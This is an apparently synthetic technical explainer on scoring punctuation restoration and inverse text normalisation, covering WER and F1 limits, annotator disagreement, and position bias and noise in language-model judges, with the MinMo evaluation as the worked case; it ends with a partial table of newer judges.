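# Reducing position bias and scoring noise when a language model ranks punctuation and text normalisation

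## Why punctuation and number formatting are hard to score

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Many recognisers produce only lower-case words, and separate software then adds the commas and full stops and writes "twenty five dollars" as "$25". A sentence often has several acceptable versions, so developers cannot compare such systems just by counting differences from one correct answer. Some developers instead ask a large language model to rank the systems' outputs. The ranking can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the outputs, and it can change when the same prompt is sent again. Developers try to reduce both effects by shuffling the outputs, repeating the ranking several times, converting the ranks into points, and averaging the points.

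### One sentence, three versions

Punctuation restoration adds punctuation to a transcript that lacks it. *BehancePR* (Lai, Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a livestreamed design lesson. The speech recogniser's output reads "change the drop down menu to content aware photoshop should automatically generate", and nothing shows that a new sentence begins at "photoshop". Text normalisation rewrites written forms as spoken words, such as "$5" as "five dollars", so that a speech synthesiser can read the text aloud. Inverse text normalisation (ITN) does the reverse, turning the recogniser's "five dollars" into "$5".

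Suppose a recogniser has produced "after lunch we spent twenty five dollars on pens paper and tape". A careful editor could defend any of these:

- Version A: After lunch, we spent $25 on pens, paper, and tape.
- Version B: After lunch we spent $25 on pens, paper and tape.
- Version C: After lunch, we spent twenty-five dollars on pens, paper and tape.

The comma before "and" is a matter of house style. Israel, Tetreault and Chodorow (2012), in *Correcting Comma Errors in Learner Essays, and Restoring Commas in Newswire Text*, point out that the Chicago Manual of Style requires it and the New York Times manual treats it as an error.

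The standard score for speech recognition is word error rate (WER). A program aligns the system's output with a reference transcript, finds the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the two, and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Because insertions count, the rate can pass 100%. Exact matching is cruder and gives credit only to an output identical to the reference.

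Suppose version A is the reference and the program splits the text at spaces, so that "lunch," and "lunch" count as different words. Version B differs from A in two of A's ten words, so its WER is 20%. Version C has "twenty-five" instead of "$25", an extra "dollars", and no comma after "paper". These three differences give it a WER of 30%. The table adds two versions that no editor would accept.

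| Output | Exact match | WER, formatting kept | WER, formatting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (the reference) | yes | 0% | 0% |
| Version B | no | 20% | 0% |
| Version C | no | 30% | 0% |
| After lunch we, spent $25 on pens, paper, and tape. | no | 20% | 0% |
| After lunch, we spent $52 on pens, paper, and tape. | no | 10% | 17% |

If the formatting is kept, a comma between subject and verb gets exactly the same penalty as version B's two legitimate omissions, and the wrong sum of money gets a smaller one. The usual fix is to run both texts through a normaliser before scoring, which lower-cases everything, strips the punctuation and spells out the numbers. (This is separate from the text normalisation being ranked.) Versions B and C then score perfectly, as they should, and the wrong sum stands out. But the misplaced comma also scores perfectly, and "$25" and "twenty-five dollars"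 become the same string, so the scores can't show which system punctuates or formats better.

Researchers who work on punctuation mostly report an F1 score instead, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's marks that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's marks that the system produced). *Mark My Words* (2025) describes how the developers of Cadence, a multilingual punctuation model, compute F1 separately for each kind of mark and average the results. F1 does count punctuation, but it still penalises valid variants. If one pools all the marks in the example, version B has two of the reference's four marks and no others, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.67. The ungrammatical version, with the comma after "we", matches on three marks out of four and scores higher, at 0.75.

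### How far people disagree

None of this would matter much if competent writers nearly always put punctuation in the same places, but whether they do depends a good deal on how agreement is counted. Israel and colleagues trained three native English speakers in comma rules for an hour, then gave them ten essays by learners of English, totalling 3,665 tokens. The annotators accepted or rejected each existing comma and inserted any they thought missing. Each pair of annotators made the same decision at 97% or 98% of the possible places.

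Most of those places are ones where nobody would dream of putting a comma, so the raw figure flatters the annotators. Cohen's kappa makes some allowance for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement one would expect by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three pairs of annotators had kappas between 0.72 and 0.81. When Israel and colleagues left out every place where both annotators wanted no comma, agreement fell to 61% for two of the pairs and 76% for the third. And these were written essays, with the writers' own commas there to lean on.

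Transcripts of spontaneous speech seem to be harder. For their corpus of livestream transcripts, Lai and colleagues hired eight people with experience of transcription, trained them on text from a two-hour recording, and had all eight punctuate the same tenth of the documents with full stops, commas, question marks and exclamation marks. Their kappa was 0.59. The annotators worked from the recogniser's text without the sound, so they saw its mistakes and had no pauses or intonation to guide them. Some of their disagreement probably came from this rather than from differences in taste.

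Readers can also disagree with professionally edited punctuation. In *Comma Restoration Using Constituency Information* (2003), Shieber and Tao cite an earlier finding that independent annotators accepted the commas in only about 86% of the test sentences, which came from the *Wall Street Journal*. A program that restored all the newspaper's commas would have scored 100% against the reference, but the annotators would still have objected to about one sentence in seven.

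People also lose marks when their punctuation has to match the original text. In *Period drama*, a Swedish master's thesis, Björkman Nilsson (2022) asked volunteers to restore punctuation and scored them against the original, just like the model. The volunteers reached an overall F1 of 81.7 against the model's 78.9, but did substantially worse than the model on full stops and commas. Björkman Nilsson found both sets of sentences satisfactory and attributed the low scores to the test, which accepted only the original punctuation even where alternatives were also correct. That seems more likely than the volunteers being poor at punctuation, although the model had also trained on government texts and may have picked up their house style. The sample outputs in *FullStop* (2023), which describes a model for Dutch, give the same impression. They contain some real mistakes, but most of the mismatches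 occur where Dutch has no strict rule and one could argue for the model's choice.

Guidelines can reduce some of the disagreement between annotators. Kolář and Lamel (2011), in *On development of consistently punctuated speech corpora*, wrote guidelines for spoken language, where many cases have no standard rule. Trained annotators used them on almost 100 hours of English and French broadcasts, and consistency improved significantly. Akita and Kawahara (2011), in *Automatic comma insertion of lecture transcripts based on multiple annotations*, instead kept the differences, modelling each annotator's comma habits separately and combining the models by voting and interpolation. This improved prediction of both the commas everyone had agreed on and those individuals had chosen.

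The scoring can also allow for optional punctuation. Israel and colleagues had annotators label each comma as required or optional, and they accepted either decision where a comma was optional. Among the repairs that keep a reference, this seems the fairest to valid variants, but it is a lot of work because someone has to find every optional place in the test set by hand. Optional commas are also not always independent. Both commas around an aside may be optional, but a writer who uses the first should also use the second.

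### Wrong references and requested styles

Number formats are also hard to score because the reference may be wrong. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models on text normalisation, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Kestrel, a rule-based system from Google, on 7,551 sentences from Wikipedia. The reference labels were Kestrel's own output.

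Numbers, like commas, can have more than one valid form. One can read the telephone number 312-236-2012 as "three twelve two thirty six twenty twelve" or digit by digit, and a scorer with one of these as its reference would mark the other as an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore automatically filtered out simple variants, such as "August fourth" against "fourth of August". They then checked by hand the 540 remaining sentences in which GPT-4 and the reference differed, and found 108 errors by GPT-4 and 174 in the reference labels. One faulty label ended "student stories of 9/11" with "nine elevenths", where GPT-4 had written "nine eleven". In at least 258 of the 540 sentences, neither text was wrong.

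The hand review reversed the ranking of the two systems. Scored against the labels alone, GPT-4 was right on about 93% of sentences and Kestrel, by construction, on all of them. After the review, GPT-4 scored 98.6% and Kestrel 97.7%. Zhang and colleagues also argue that scoring needs more categories than right and wrong. For example, a date of birth written "03-02-2001" should become "march second two thousand one". A string of spoken digits would be unsuitable, but a listener could still recover the date from it, which they couldn't do if a digit were missing.

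A developer can remove part of the ambiguity by specifying the style they want. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set that does this. Existing speech corpora follow conflicting conventions. LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, spells numbers out and puts everything in lower case, while Earnings-22, a set of company earnings calls, mixes digits and words. A system's place on a leaderboard therefore depends partly on which conventions it follows. The new test set pairs each of 3,210 recordings from seven corpora with an instruction and a reference transcript that follows it. The instructions concern numbers and symbols, names, hesitations and repetitions, or case and punctuation. A language model drafted the instructions and references, and people checked them. For scoring, Koluguri and colleagues wrote a "preference-aware" normaliser, which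 skips any clean-up step that would erase the requested feature.

They ran four systems with an ordinary prompt, then reran the three that accept instructions with the instruction added. The figures below are word error rates in per cent.

| System | Case and punctuation, ordinary prompt, standard WER | Case and punctuation, ordinary prompt, preference-aware WER | Case and punctuation, instructed, preference-aware WER | Numbers, instructed, preference-aware WER | Names, instructed, preference-aware WER |
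|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 3.75 | 9.40 | – | – | – |
| Canary-Qwen | 3.59 | 10.08 | 10.04 | 11.32 | 4.90 |
| Phi-4 | 3.93 | 5.88 | 27.23 | 11.10 | 5.28 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.32 | 10.01 | 9.82 | 9.84 | 12.68 |

On case and punctuation with the ordinary prompt, Phi-4 moves from last place to first when the scorer keeps the formatting. But that prompt doesn't specify a style, so the second column mostly measures how well each system's default style matches the references. Much of Phi-4's lead also comes from the LibriSpeech recordings, where it scored 2.55% and the other three scored between 10.5% and 10.9%. When the prompt does specify a style, Phi-4 drops to last again. On some of the earnings calls it produced text that was not a transcription, and its error rate on that corpus rose to 515%.

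Among the instructed systems, Qwen3-Omni comes first on numbers and last on names, because it inserted names from the prompt that nobody in the recording had spoken. Koluguri and colleagues describe its lead on numbers as invisible under standard scoring. That is an overstatement, because Qwen3-Omni also had the best standard rate on the same instructed runs, at 5.25%, compared with 6.23% for Phi-4 and 6.43% for Canary-Qwen. The evidence that standard scoring hides real differences is much stronger for capitalisation and punctuation than for numbers.

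An instruction can specify whether to write "$25" or "twenty-five dollars", but it is much less help in deciding where commas go. Two versions of a sentence with different commas can both satisfy a request for correct punctuation, but the scorer has only one of them as its reference.

### Letting a language model judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess the outputs of other systems. Because it can work without a reference, it can in principle accept both versions A and B and still penalise a comma between subject and verb. *Mark My Words* reports a related use, in which the developers of Cadence had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assess the punctuation of their test data. Gemini checked the references, and the competing systems still received F1 scores. A more ambitious use is to have the judge compare the systems' outputs, called candidates, with each other.

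Developers can put the question in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one candidate at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two candidates or declares a tie. In listwise ranking, it puts three or more candidates in order. Comparing four systems on one sentence takes four pointwise prompts, six pairwise prompts if the judge sees each pair once, or one listwise prompt.

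Versions A, B and C are all good sentences, so a judge that scores them one at a time could reasonably give each a 5. A finer scale might not help much, because the judge would have to apply the difference between 87 and 88 consistently across prompts without seeing another version for comparison. Ranking the versions side by side lets the judge ignore the words they share and compare only the differences, such as a comma or a dollar sign. The developers of the voice model MinMo used a language model to rank formatted transcripts in this way.

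Ranking has its own drawbacks. It doesn't show how good the transcripts are, because the best of four poor transcripts gets the same rank as the best of four good ones. A judge that must produce a strict order will also put one of two equally good versions below the other for no reason that a reader would recognise. Experiments are needed to test whether the resulting order matches what people prefer. Even when a judge assesses punctuation very well, the order it returns can depend partly on how the developer prompted it.

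Position bias means that a candidate's place in the prompt systematically affects the verdict it receives. A judge biased towards the first position might rank version A above version B when A is listed first, but reverse the ranking when the developer swaps them.

Run-to-run noise is variation in the verdict when the developer sends the same prompt again. One common source is sampling. Language models usually draw each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so two nearly equal candidates can swap ranks between runs.

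## How the MinMo evaluation shuffles, repeats and converts ranks to points

MinMo is a voice model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. According to the team's project page, FunAudioLLM's *MinMo*, it has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 million hours of speech. When the developers presented it in January 2025, they compared its punctuation and ITN with those of two other speech recognisers, SenseVoice-L and OpenAI's whisper-large-v3. SenseVoice-L is a related model that supplied the starting parameters for MinMo's voice encoder.

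The developers considered both tasks subjective, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rank the three systems' outputs for each sentence. First place earned 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1, and a system's final score was its average points. To make the rankings less uncertain, the developers shuffled the outputs and had GPT-4 Turbo rank each full set in several rounds.

The recordings came from the Chinese and English parts of FLEURS, a multilingual speech dataset whose sentences cover subjects such as nature, politics, science, travel and sport. Each sentence has an index number that links it to its translations in the other languages (*FLEURS*, 2022), so the Chinese and English parts have much the same content.

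### The two prompts

The developers wrote one prompt for punctuation and one for ITN. Each contained the three candidates but no reference transcript, so GPT-4 Turbo had to rely on its own judgement of good formatting.

Each prompt restricts the comparison to one aspect, which matters because the three systems transcribe the audio separately and their outputs can differ in words as well as punctuation. Without the restriction, a system that transcribed a name incorrectly might lose first place for punctuation. The punctuation prompt also excludes differences between full-width and half-width characters, so a system should not rank lower for a correctly placed Western comma, which is about half as wide as a standard Chinese one.

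The judge may give equal ranks, which spares it the arbitrary choices that a strict order forces.

GPT-4 Turbo also had to return the ranking "without any explanation", in a form such as "a:1; b:3; c:2". A short answer uses few tokens and is easy for a program to read. But unlike later models that reason before they answer, GPT-4 Turbo had to rank the sentences without first working through them. The developers didn't test whether explanations would have changed the rankings.

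The developers asked for results in order of ranking, but their sample answer lists them in order of letter. Some answers may have come back as "a:1; c:2; b:3", which a program that reads only the numbers from left to right would misread. The sample also ranks option a first, which might bias an undecided judge towards the first candidate. Shuffling should at least spread that advantage over the three systems.

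Neither prompt defines good formatting, so GPT-4 Turbo had to judge whether one misplaced full stop is worse than two missing commas, or whether "$25" is better than "twenty-five dollars". Cadence's developers, by contrast, gave Gemini a rubric when they had it check their test data. *Mark My Words* shows that the rubric had separate scores from 1 to 5 for sentence endings, commas and similar marks, quotation marks, apostrophes and hyphens, and everything else.

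### One item from start to finish

Suppose a speaker says "the museum opens at nine but on mondays when entry is free it opens at noon", and three invented systems punctuate it as follows:

- System X: The museum opens at nine, but on Mondays, when entry is free, it opens at noon.
- System Y: The museum opens at nine but on Mondays, when entry is free, it opens at noon.
- System Z: The museum opens at nine but, on Mondays when entry is free it opens at noon.

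In each round, a program puts the three sentences in a new random order, labels them a, b and c, and records which system is behind each letter. It inserts the sentences into the prompt without the systems' names. In round 1, option a is system Y's sentence, b is Z's and c is X's. The judge returns "a:2; b:3; c:1". The program matches the letters to the systems and gives Y 2 points for second place, Z 1 point for third and X 3 points for first.

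| Round | Systems behind a, b, c | Judge's output | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, Z, X | a:2; b:3; c:1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | a:3; b:1; c:2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Y, X, Z | a:1; b:1; c:3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | | 3.00 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

In round 3 the judge puts X and Y in joint first place, and both get 3 points. With three candidates, the points for a rank are simply 4 minus the rank, so over a whole test set

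score = sum of (4 − rank) over all items and rounds / (number of items × number of rounds)

Mapping letters back to systems is the step most likely to go wrong unnoticed. If the programmer forgets it and always credits a to X, b to Y and c to Z, the same three outputs give X an average of 2.00, Y 2.33 and Z 2.00. System Y wins, and the best and worst sentences tie. Over many items, this error would pull the three systems' scores together, and any remaining differences would reflect the judge's preference for certain positions.

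A subtler mistake is to apply the recorded order in the wrong direction. Three candidates have six possible orders. Four of them either leave every candidate in place or swap just two, so the lookup gives the same answer in both directions. The other two move all three candidates, and the mistake then produces wrong points. The final scores would be wrong but plausible. A simple check is to include a candidate with no punctuation and see whether it finishes last in all six orders.

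### The results

MinMo had the highest average in both tasks and both languages.

| Task and language | MinMo | whisper-large-v3 | SenseVoice-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, Chinese | 2.65 | 1.23 | 2.49 |
| Punctuation, English | 2.58 | 2.49 | 1.40 |
| ITN, Chinese | 2.61 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| ITN, English | 2.57 | 2.43 | 1.48 |

MinMo leads the runner-up by 0.09 to 0.16 points, and the runner-up leads the third system by at least 0.95. The scores therefore show most clearly that Whisper did badly in Chinese and SenseVoice-L did badly in English. They are much weaker evidence that MinMo is better than the stronger of the two in each language.

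If the judge had always returned a strict order, each verdict would have been worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, and each row would add up to 6. The rows actually add up to 6.37, 6.47, 6.48 and 6.48, probably because the developers gave tied candidates the full points for their shared rank, as in round 3 of the example. If so, a tie adds between 1 and 3 points to a verdict's total, and somewhere between an eighth and a half of the verdicts contained one.

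The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the ITN test. If a sentence contains no number, date or similar expression, the judge has nothing to compare and should put all three systems in joint first place. Each such verdict adds 3 points, so at most 16% of the ITN verdicts can have been three-way ties for first. It would be surprising if five in six sentences on general topics contained something to convert. Unless the developers selected suitable sentences, which they don't mention doing, GPT-4 Turbo probably ranked quite a few on something other than ITN. Punctuation is a likely candidate, because five of the six pairs of ITN and punctuation scores differ by 0.08 or less. The scores could also be close because a system that does one task well tends to do the other well.

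### What the developers left out

Anyone repeating the test would have to guess several settings. The developers mention "multiple scoring rounds" without giving a number. They also describe the shuffling as part of preparing the test data, so it is unclear whether they reshuffled the candidates for each round, as in the worked example, or shuffled them once per item and reused that order. If they reused the order, repeating the ranking would reduce run-to-run noise, but each candidate would keep whatever advantage its position gave it on that item.

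The MinMo paper doesn't give the judge's sampling settings, specify the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, or explain how it handled answers that a program couldn't read. GPT-4 Turbo is also now hard to get, and OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives October 23, 2026 as the date for its removal from the API.

The size of the test set is also unknown, and the developers describe it in their benchmark overview as an in-house set rather than FLEURS. For comparison, LMMs-Lab's *fleurs*, a copy of the FLEURS test data, has 945 Mandarin and 647 English rows. If the difference between two systems' points, averaged over the rounds for each sentence, has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average difference over 647 sentences would be about 0.04. MinMo's smallest lead of 0.09 would then be a little over two standard errors. With 100 sentences, the standard error would be 0.10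 and the same lead could easily be due to chance. The developers published no error bars.

The MinMo developers also published no results without shuffling or with a single round, so their evaluation shows how to combine the remedies but not how much either of them helped. They reported no human scores for punctuation or ITN to compare with the language model's rankings. They did report both human and language-model scores for a related task, rewriting spoken language as formal prose, and MinMo scored slightly lower on both than a model based on Qwen2.5-7B.

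### Swapping and voting in interactive speech recognition

A more recent evaluation in speech recognition does specify its number of rounds and test what repetition adds. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets users correct a transcript by speaking to it. To count the transcripts that get the meaning wrong, they had the language model Qwen3-32B judge whether each transcript meant the same as a reference, ignoring punctuation and filler words. The study is therefore relevant to the method of repeated judging, but not to which system punctuates best.

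In each round, the judge sees the pair twice, once with the transcript first and once with the reference first. The round counts as a pass only if both answers are "equivalent". A transcript passes overall if it passes at least two of the three rounds. The share of transcripts that fail is the sentence-level semantic error rate.

This way of combining answers differs from MinMo's in an important respect. When MinMo's judge changes its mind between rounds, the candidates receive something in between. Here, a judge that changes its mind when the order changes fails the transcript for that round. If each call has an independent chance *p* of returning "equivalent", a round passes with probability *q* = *p*², and the transcript passes with probability

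3*q*² − 2*q*³

This is 91% for a clear case with *p* = 0.9, almost the same as for a single call, but only 16% for a borderline case with *p* = 0.5. The protocol makes the labels more stable, but partly by counting doubtful cases as errors.

The published error rates fit this. *Interactive ASR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, used the same recogniser and judge model but called the judge only once per transcript. Before any user corrections, it reported error rates of 14.12% on GigaSpeech (English), 15.56% on WenetSpeech (Mandarin) and 26.89% on ASRU2019 (mixed Mandarin and English). With swapping and voting, Jiang and colleagues measured 21.47%, 19.46% and 28.57%. Other parts of the set-up may also have changed, so the stricter rule may not account for the whole increase.

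To see whether voting improved the judge, Jiang and colleagues had 25 non-experts and 5 experts label 120 transcripts, 40 from each of these datasets. They then measured the correlation between the judge's labels and the average human label, repeating the judge's labelling five times. The average correlation was 0.8543 with one round of voting and 0.8628 with three. Five or seven rounds did no better than three overall. The gain of 0.0085 is small compared with the variation between runs, where the standard deviation was between 0.025 and 0.029 on the individual datasets. All the variants used both orders, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of swapping.

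The earlier version does not fill that gap, because it used a different group of annotators. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.8281 with a single call in a single order, but the human experts' correlations also rose between the two studies. Averaged over the three datasets, the judge's and the experts' correlations each rose by about 0.04, even though the protocol changes did not apply to the experts. The new human labels could therefore explain the judge's whole gain.

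## How the order of candidates changes the ranking

Researchers measure position bias by giving a judge the same candidates in different orders and checking whether the same one wins each time. A changed verdict could also come from run-to-run noise, so they have to separate the two effects. They also want to know which position the judge favours.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, define three measures for this purpose. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives the same answer to the same prompt. With *N* prompts, *n*ⱼ runs of prompt *j*, and *m*ⱼ runs that return the most common answer to that prompt,

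repetition stability = (1/*N*) × Σ (*m*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

A judge that answers "A, A, B" scores 2/3 on that prompt. The flip rate is one minus the repetition stability.

Position consistency is the share of items on which the same candidate wins in every order. Preference fairness shows whether the other items lean towards the first or the last position. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on ten sentences, once with X first and once with Y first:

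| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Class | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | consistent | 4 |
| Y | Y | consistent | 2 |
| X | Y | favours the first | 3 |
| Y | X | favours the last | 1 |

The position consistency is 6/10, or 0.6. For preference fairness, let *p* be the number of sentences that favour the first position, *r* the number that favour the last, and *n* the total. Shi and colleagues multiply *p* and *r* by their shares of the inconsistent sentences, subtract, and rescale the result. A judge that always picks the first candidate then scores −1, and one that always picks the last scores +1. For pairs, the formula simplifies:

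preference fairness = [*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*)] / *n* = (*r* − *p*) / *n*

Here it is (1 − 3)/10 = −0.2, a mild preference for the first position.

No single measure is enough. A judge that tossed a coin would have a position consistency of about 0.5, but its preference fairness would be near 0 because it would not prefer either position. Its repetition stability over three runs would be about 0.75, which is very low for a choice between two options. A judge that always picked the first candidate on half the sentences and the last on the other half would also have a preference fairness of 0, even though the order decided every verdict.

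### Judges from 2023 and 2024

Early measurements found that the order of the answers had a large effect on the verdict. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4 compare ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them. ChatGPT favoured whichever answer came second. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, and swapping the answers changed the verdict on 66 of the 80 questions. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and the verdict changed on 37 questions.

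A month later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a harder case in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots, and had GPT-3.5 answer each one twice to produce pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 picked the same winner in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2%, and Claude-v1, Anthropic's early 2023 model, for 23.8%. When the order changed their pick, all three mostly favoured the first answer.

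Some of Claude-v1's bias was towards the label rather than the position. It favoured the first answer in 75.0% of the pairs under the standard prompt, but in 11.2% after Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants. If an evaluation always labels the first candidate "a", as MinMo's prompts do, its results can't separate a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

Shi and colleagues then ran a much larger study, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. Eight of the tasks were the MT-Bench categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. The other 14 came from DevBench, where the candidates are software design documents. About 40 models produced the candidates. On MT-Bench the judges compared each model's answer with Vicuna-13B's, and on DevBench with a human's. To measure repetition stability, the study ran each judge three times on a sample of the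 prompts. The table gives results for eight of the judges, with the date of each version.

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
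| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence that noise isn't the main reason verdicts change with the order. It almost never changed its answer to a repeated prompt, but it changed its verdict on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs when the order changed. For GPT-4 Turbo, the model that judged MinMo, noise could account for at most about half of the changes. Its repetition stability of 0.94 over three runs means that two runs of the same prompt disagree at most 12% of the time, while two runs with the order swapped disagreed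 25% of the time.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfectly balanced on MT-Bench but favoured the last candidate on DevBench, while GPT-4 shifted towards favouring the first. Shi and colleagues also tested Llama 4 Scout, an April 2025 model, in an appendix. Its position consistency was 0.79 on MT-Bench but only 0.12 on DevBench, where it nearly always picked the last candidate. A judge with a good record on chatbot answers may therefore be less fair on punctuation.

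### Candidates that differ by a comma

Shi and colleagues found that order matters most when the candidates are about equally good. They measured the gap in quality using the judges' own verdicts. With two candidates, each consistent win counts as 1, each tie or inconsistent pair of verdicts counts as ½, and the gap is the distance between the resulting win rate and ½. Every judge became more consistent as the gap grew.

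Some of this pattern comes from counting inconsistent verdicts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards ½. A candidate whose every result depended on the order would have a gap of zero, however good it was. The gap can't be larger than half the position consistency, so a large gap guarantees high consistency, and the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

The 2023 studies support the same conclusion with less circularity, because they compared models that were already known to differ in strength. With GPT-4 as the judge, Zheng and colleagues found these results for GPT-3.5's answers against three other models:

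| GPT-3.5 against | Same winner in both orders | Favours the first | Favours the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 (close in quality) | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-13B (much weaker) | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when it compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca-13B. But a weak judge can fail even on an easy comparison. When ChatGPT was the judge, it changed its verdict on 52.5% of the questions comparing Vicuna with Alpaca.

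A simple model explains why the gap matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, treat a verdict as the sum of two influences, the difference in quality as the judge perceives it (*q*) and its preference for the first position (*b*). Leaving out their terms for length and model family, the probability that the first candidate wins is

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + *b*))

When the better candidate comes second, *b* works against it. Suppose *b* is 0.5, so that the judge picks the first of two equally good candidates 62% of the time. The better candidate's chances are then as follows:

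| Difference in quality (*q*) | Better candidate wins when first | Better candidate wins when second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (large) | 97% | 92% |
| 1 (moderate) | 82% | 62% |
| 0.2 (very small) | 67% | 43% |

The same bias is almost harmless in the top row but reverses the usual winner in the bottom row. A comma between subject and verb might belong in one of the first two rows, but an optional comma after "After lunch" surely belongs in the last, and many sentences from two good punctuation systems will differ only in this way. With 3 points for first place and 2 for second, a bias of this size would give one of two equally good systems an average lead of 0.24 points if the prompt always listed it first. MinMo's leads over the runner-up were only 0.09 to 0.16 points.

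The model also shows why researchers need both orders. On the log-odds scale, candidate X's advantage over Y is *q* + *b* when X comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second. Half the sum is *q*, the preference for X, and half the difference is *b*, the position bias. One order gives only one of the two advantages, so researchers cannot separate the preference from the bias. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses both orders to estimate bias from verdicts, and finds systematic order effects when GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) judged summaries. A single verdict shows only which candidate won, not the odds, so the estimate needs many items.

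None of these experiments tested punctuation, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Using short candidates probably doesn't reduce position bias, because Shi and colleagues found that the bias was barely related to the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt. Subject matter made more difference in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4's verdicts were consistent for 86% of the pairs in mathematics and in coding, but for only 42% in writing. Writing usually has no single correct answer, and optional punctuation is more like writing in this respect.

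### Newer judges

One recent study suggests that position bias has largely gone away. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Shi and colleagues', which has the same main title), tested five models as judges between April and June 2025: GPT-4o (May 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both spring 2025), and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). Each judge saw 50 pairs of answers and could choose A, B or a tie. Soumik calculated position bias as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. It was at most 0.04 for every judge, which Soumik called negligible.

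But the two answers in each pair were identical, so a judge could score zero bias just by noticing the match and declaring a tie, whatever it would do with two different texts. Zheng and colleagues had already seen this in 2023. The three judges that chose inconsistently between similar answers, including Claude-v1, whose consistency was 23.8%, always declared a tie between identical ones, so all three would have passed Soumik's test.

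*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found the same split in newer judges. They always declared a tie between identical plain-text candidates, in either order, but the order affected some verdicts when only one candidate displayed what looked like citations. For GPT-5.5, one of the less sensitive judges, that candidate's win rate changed by 2.7 percentage points with the order.

Soumik also found order effects on real pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where counting a verdict that changed with the order as a tie raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties from 3% to 14%. Soumik distinguishes position bias, a preference for one slot, from position sensitivity, a tendency to change the verdict when the order changes. Both are errors for a developer who wants to know which of two similar transcripts is better.

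Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a more relevant test, because their candidates were different answers. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including all five of Soumik's. They measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 0.5, over MT-Bench pairs shown in both orders. The table shows the eight judges released in 2026 and, for comparison, Soumik's five and the most biased of the 21.

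| Judge | Released | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.015 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 |
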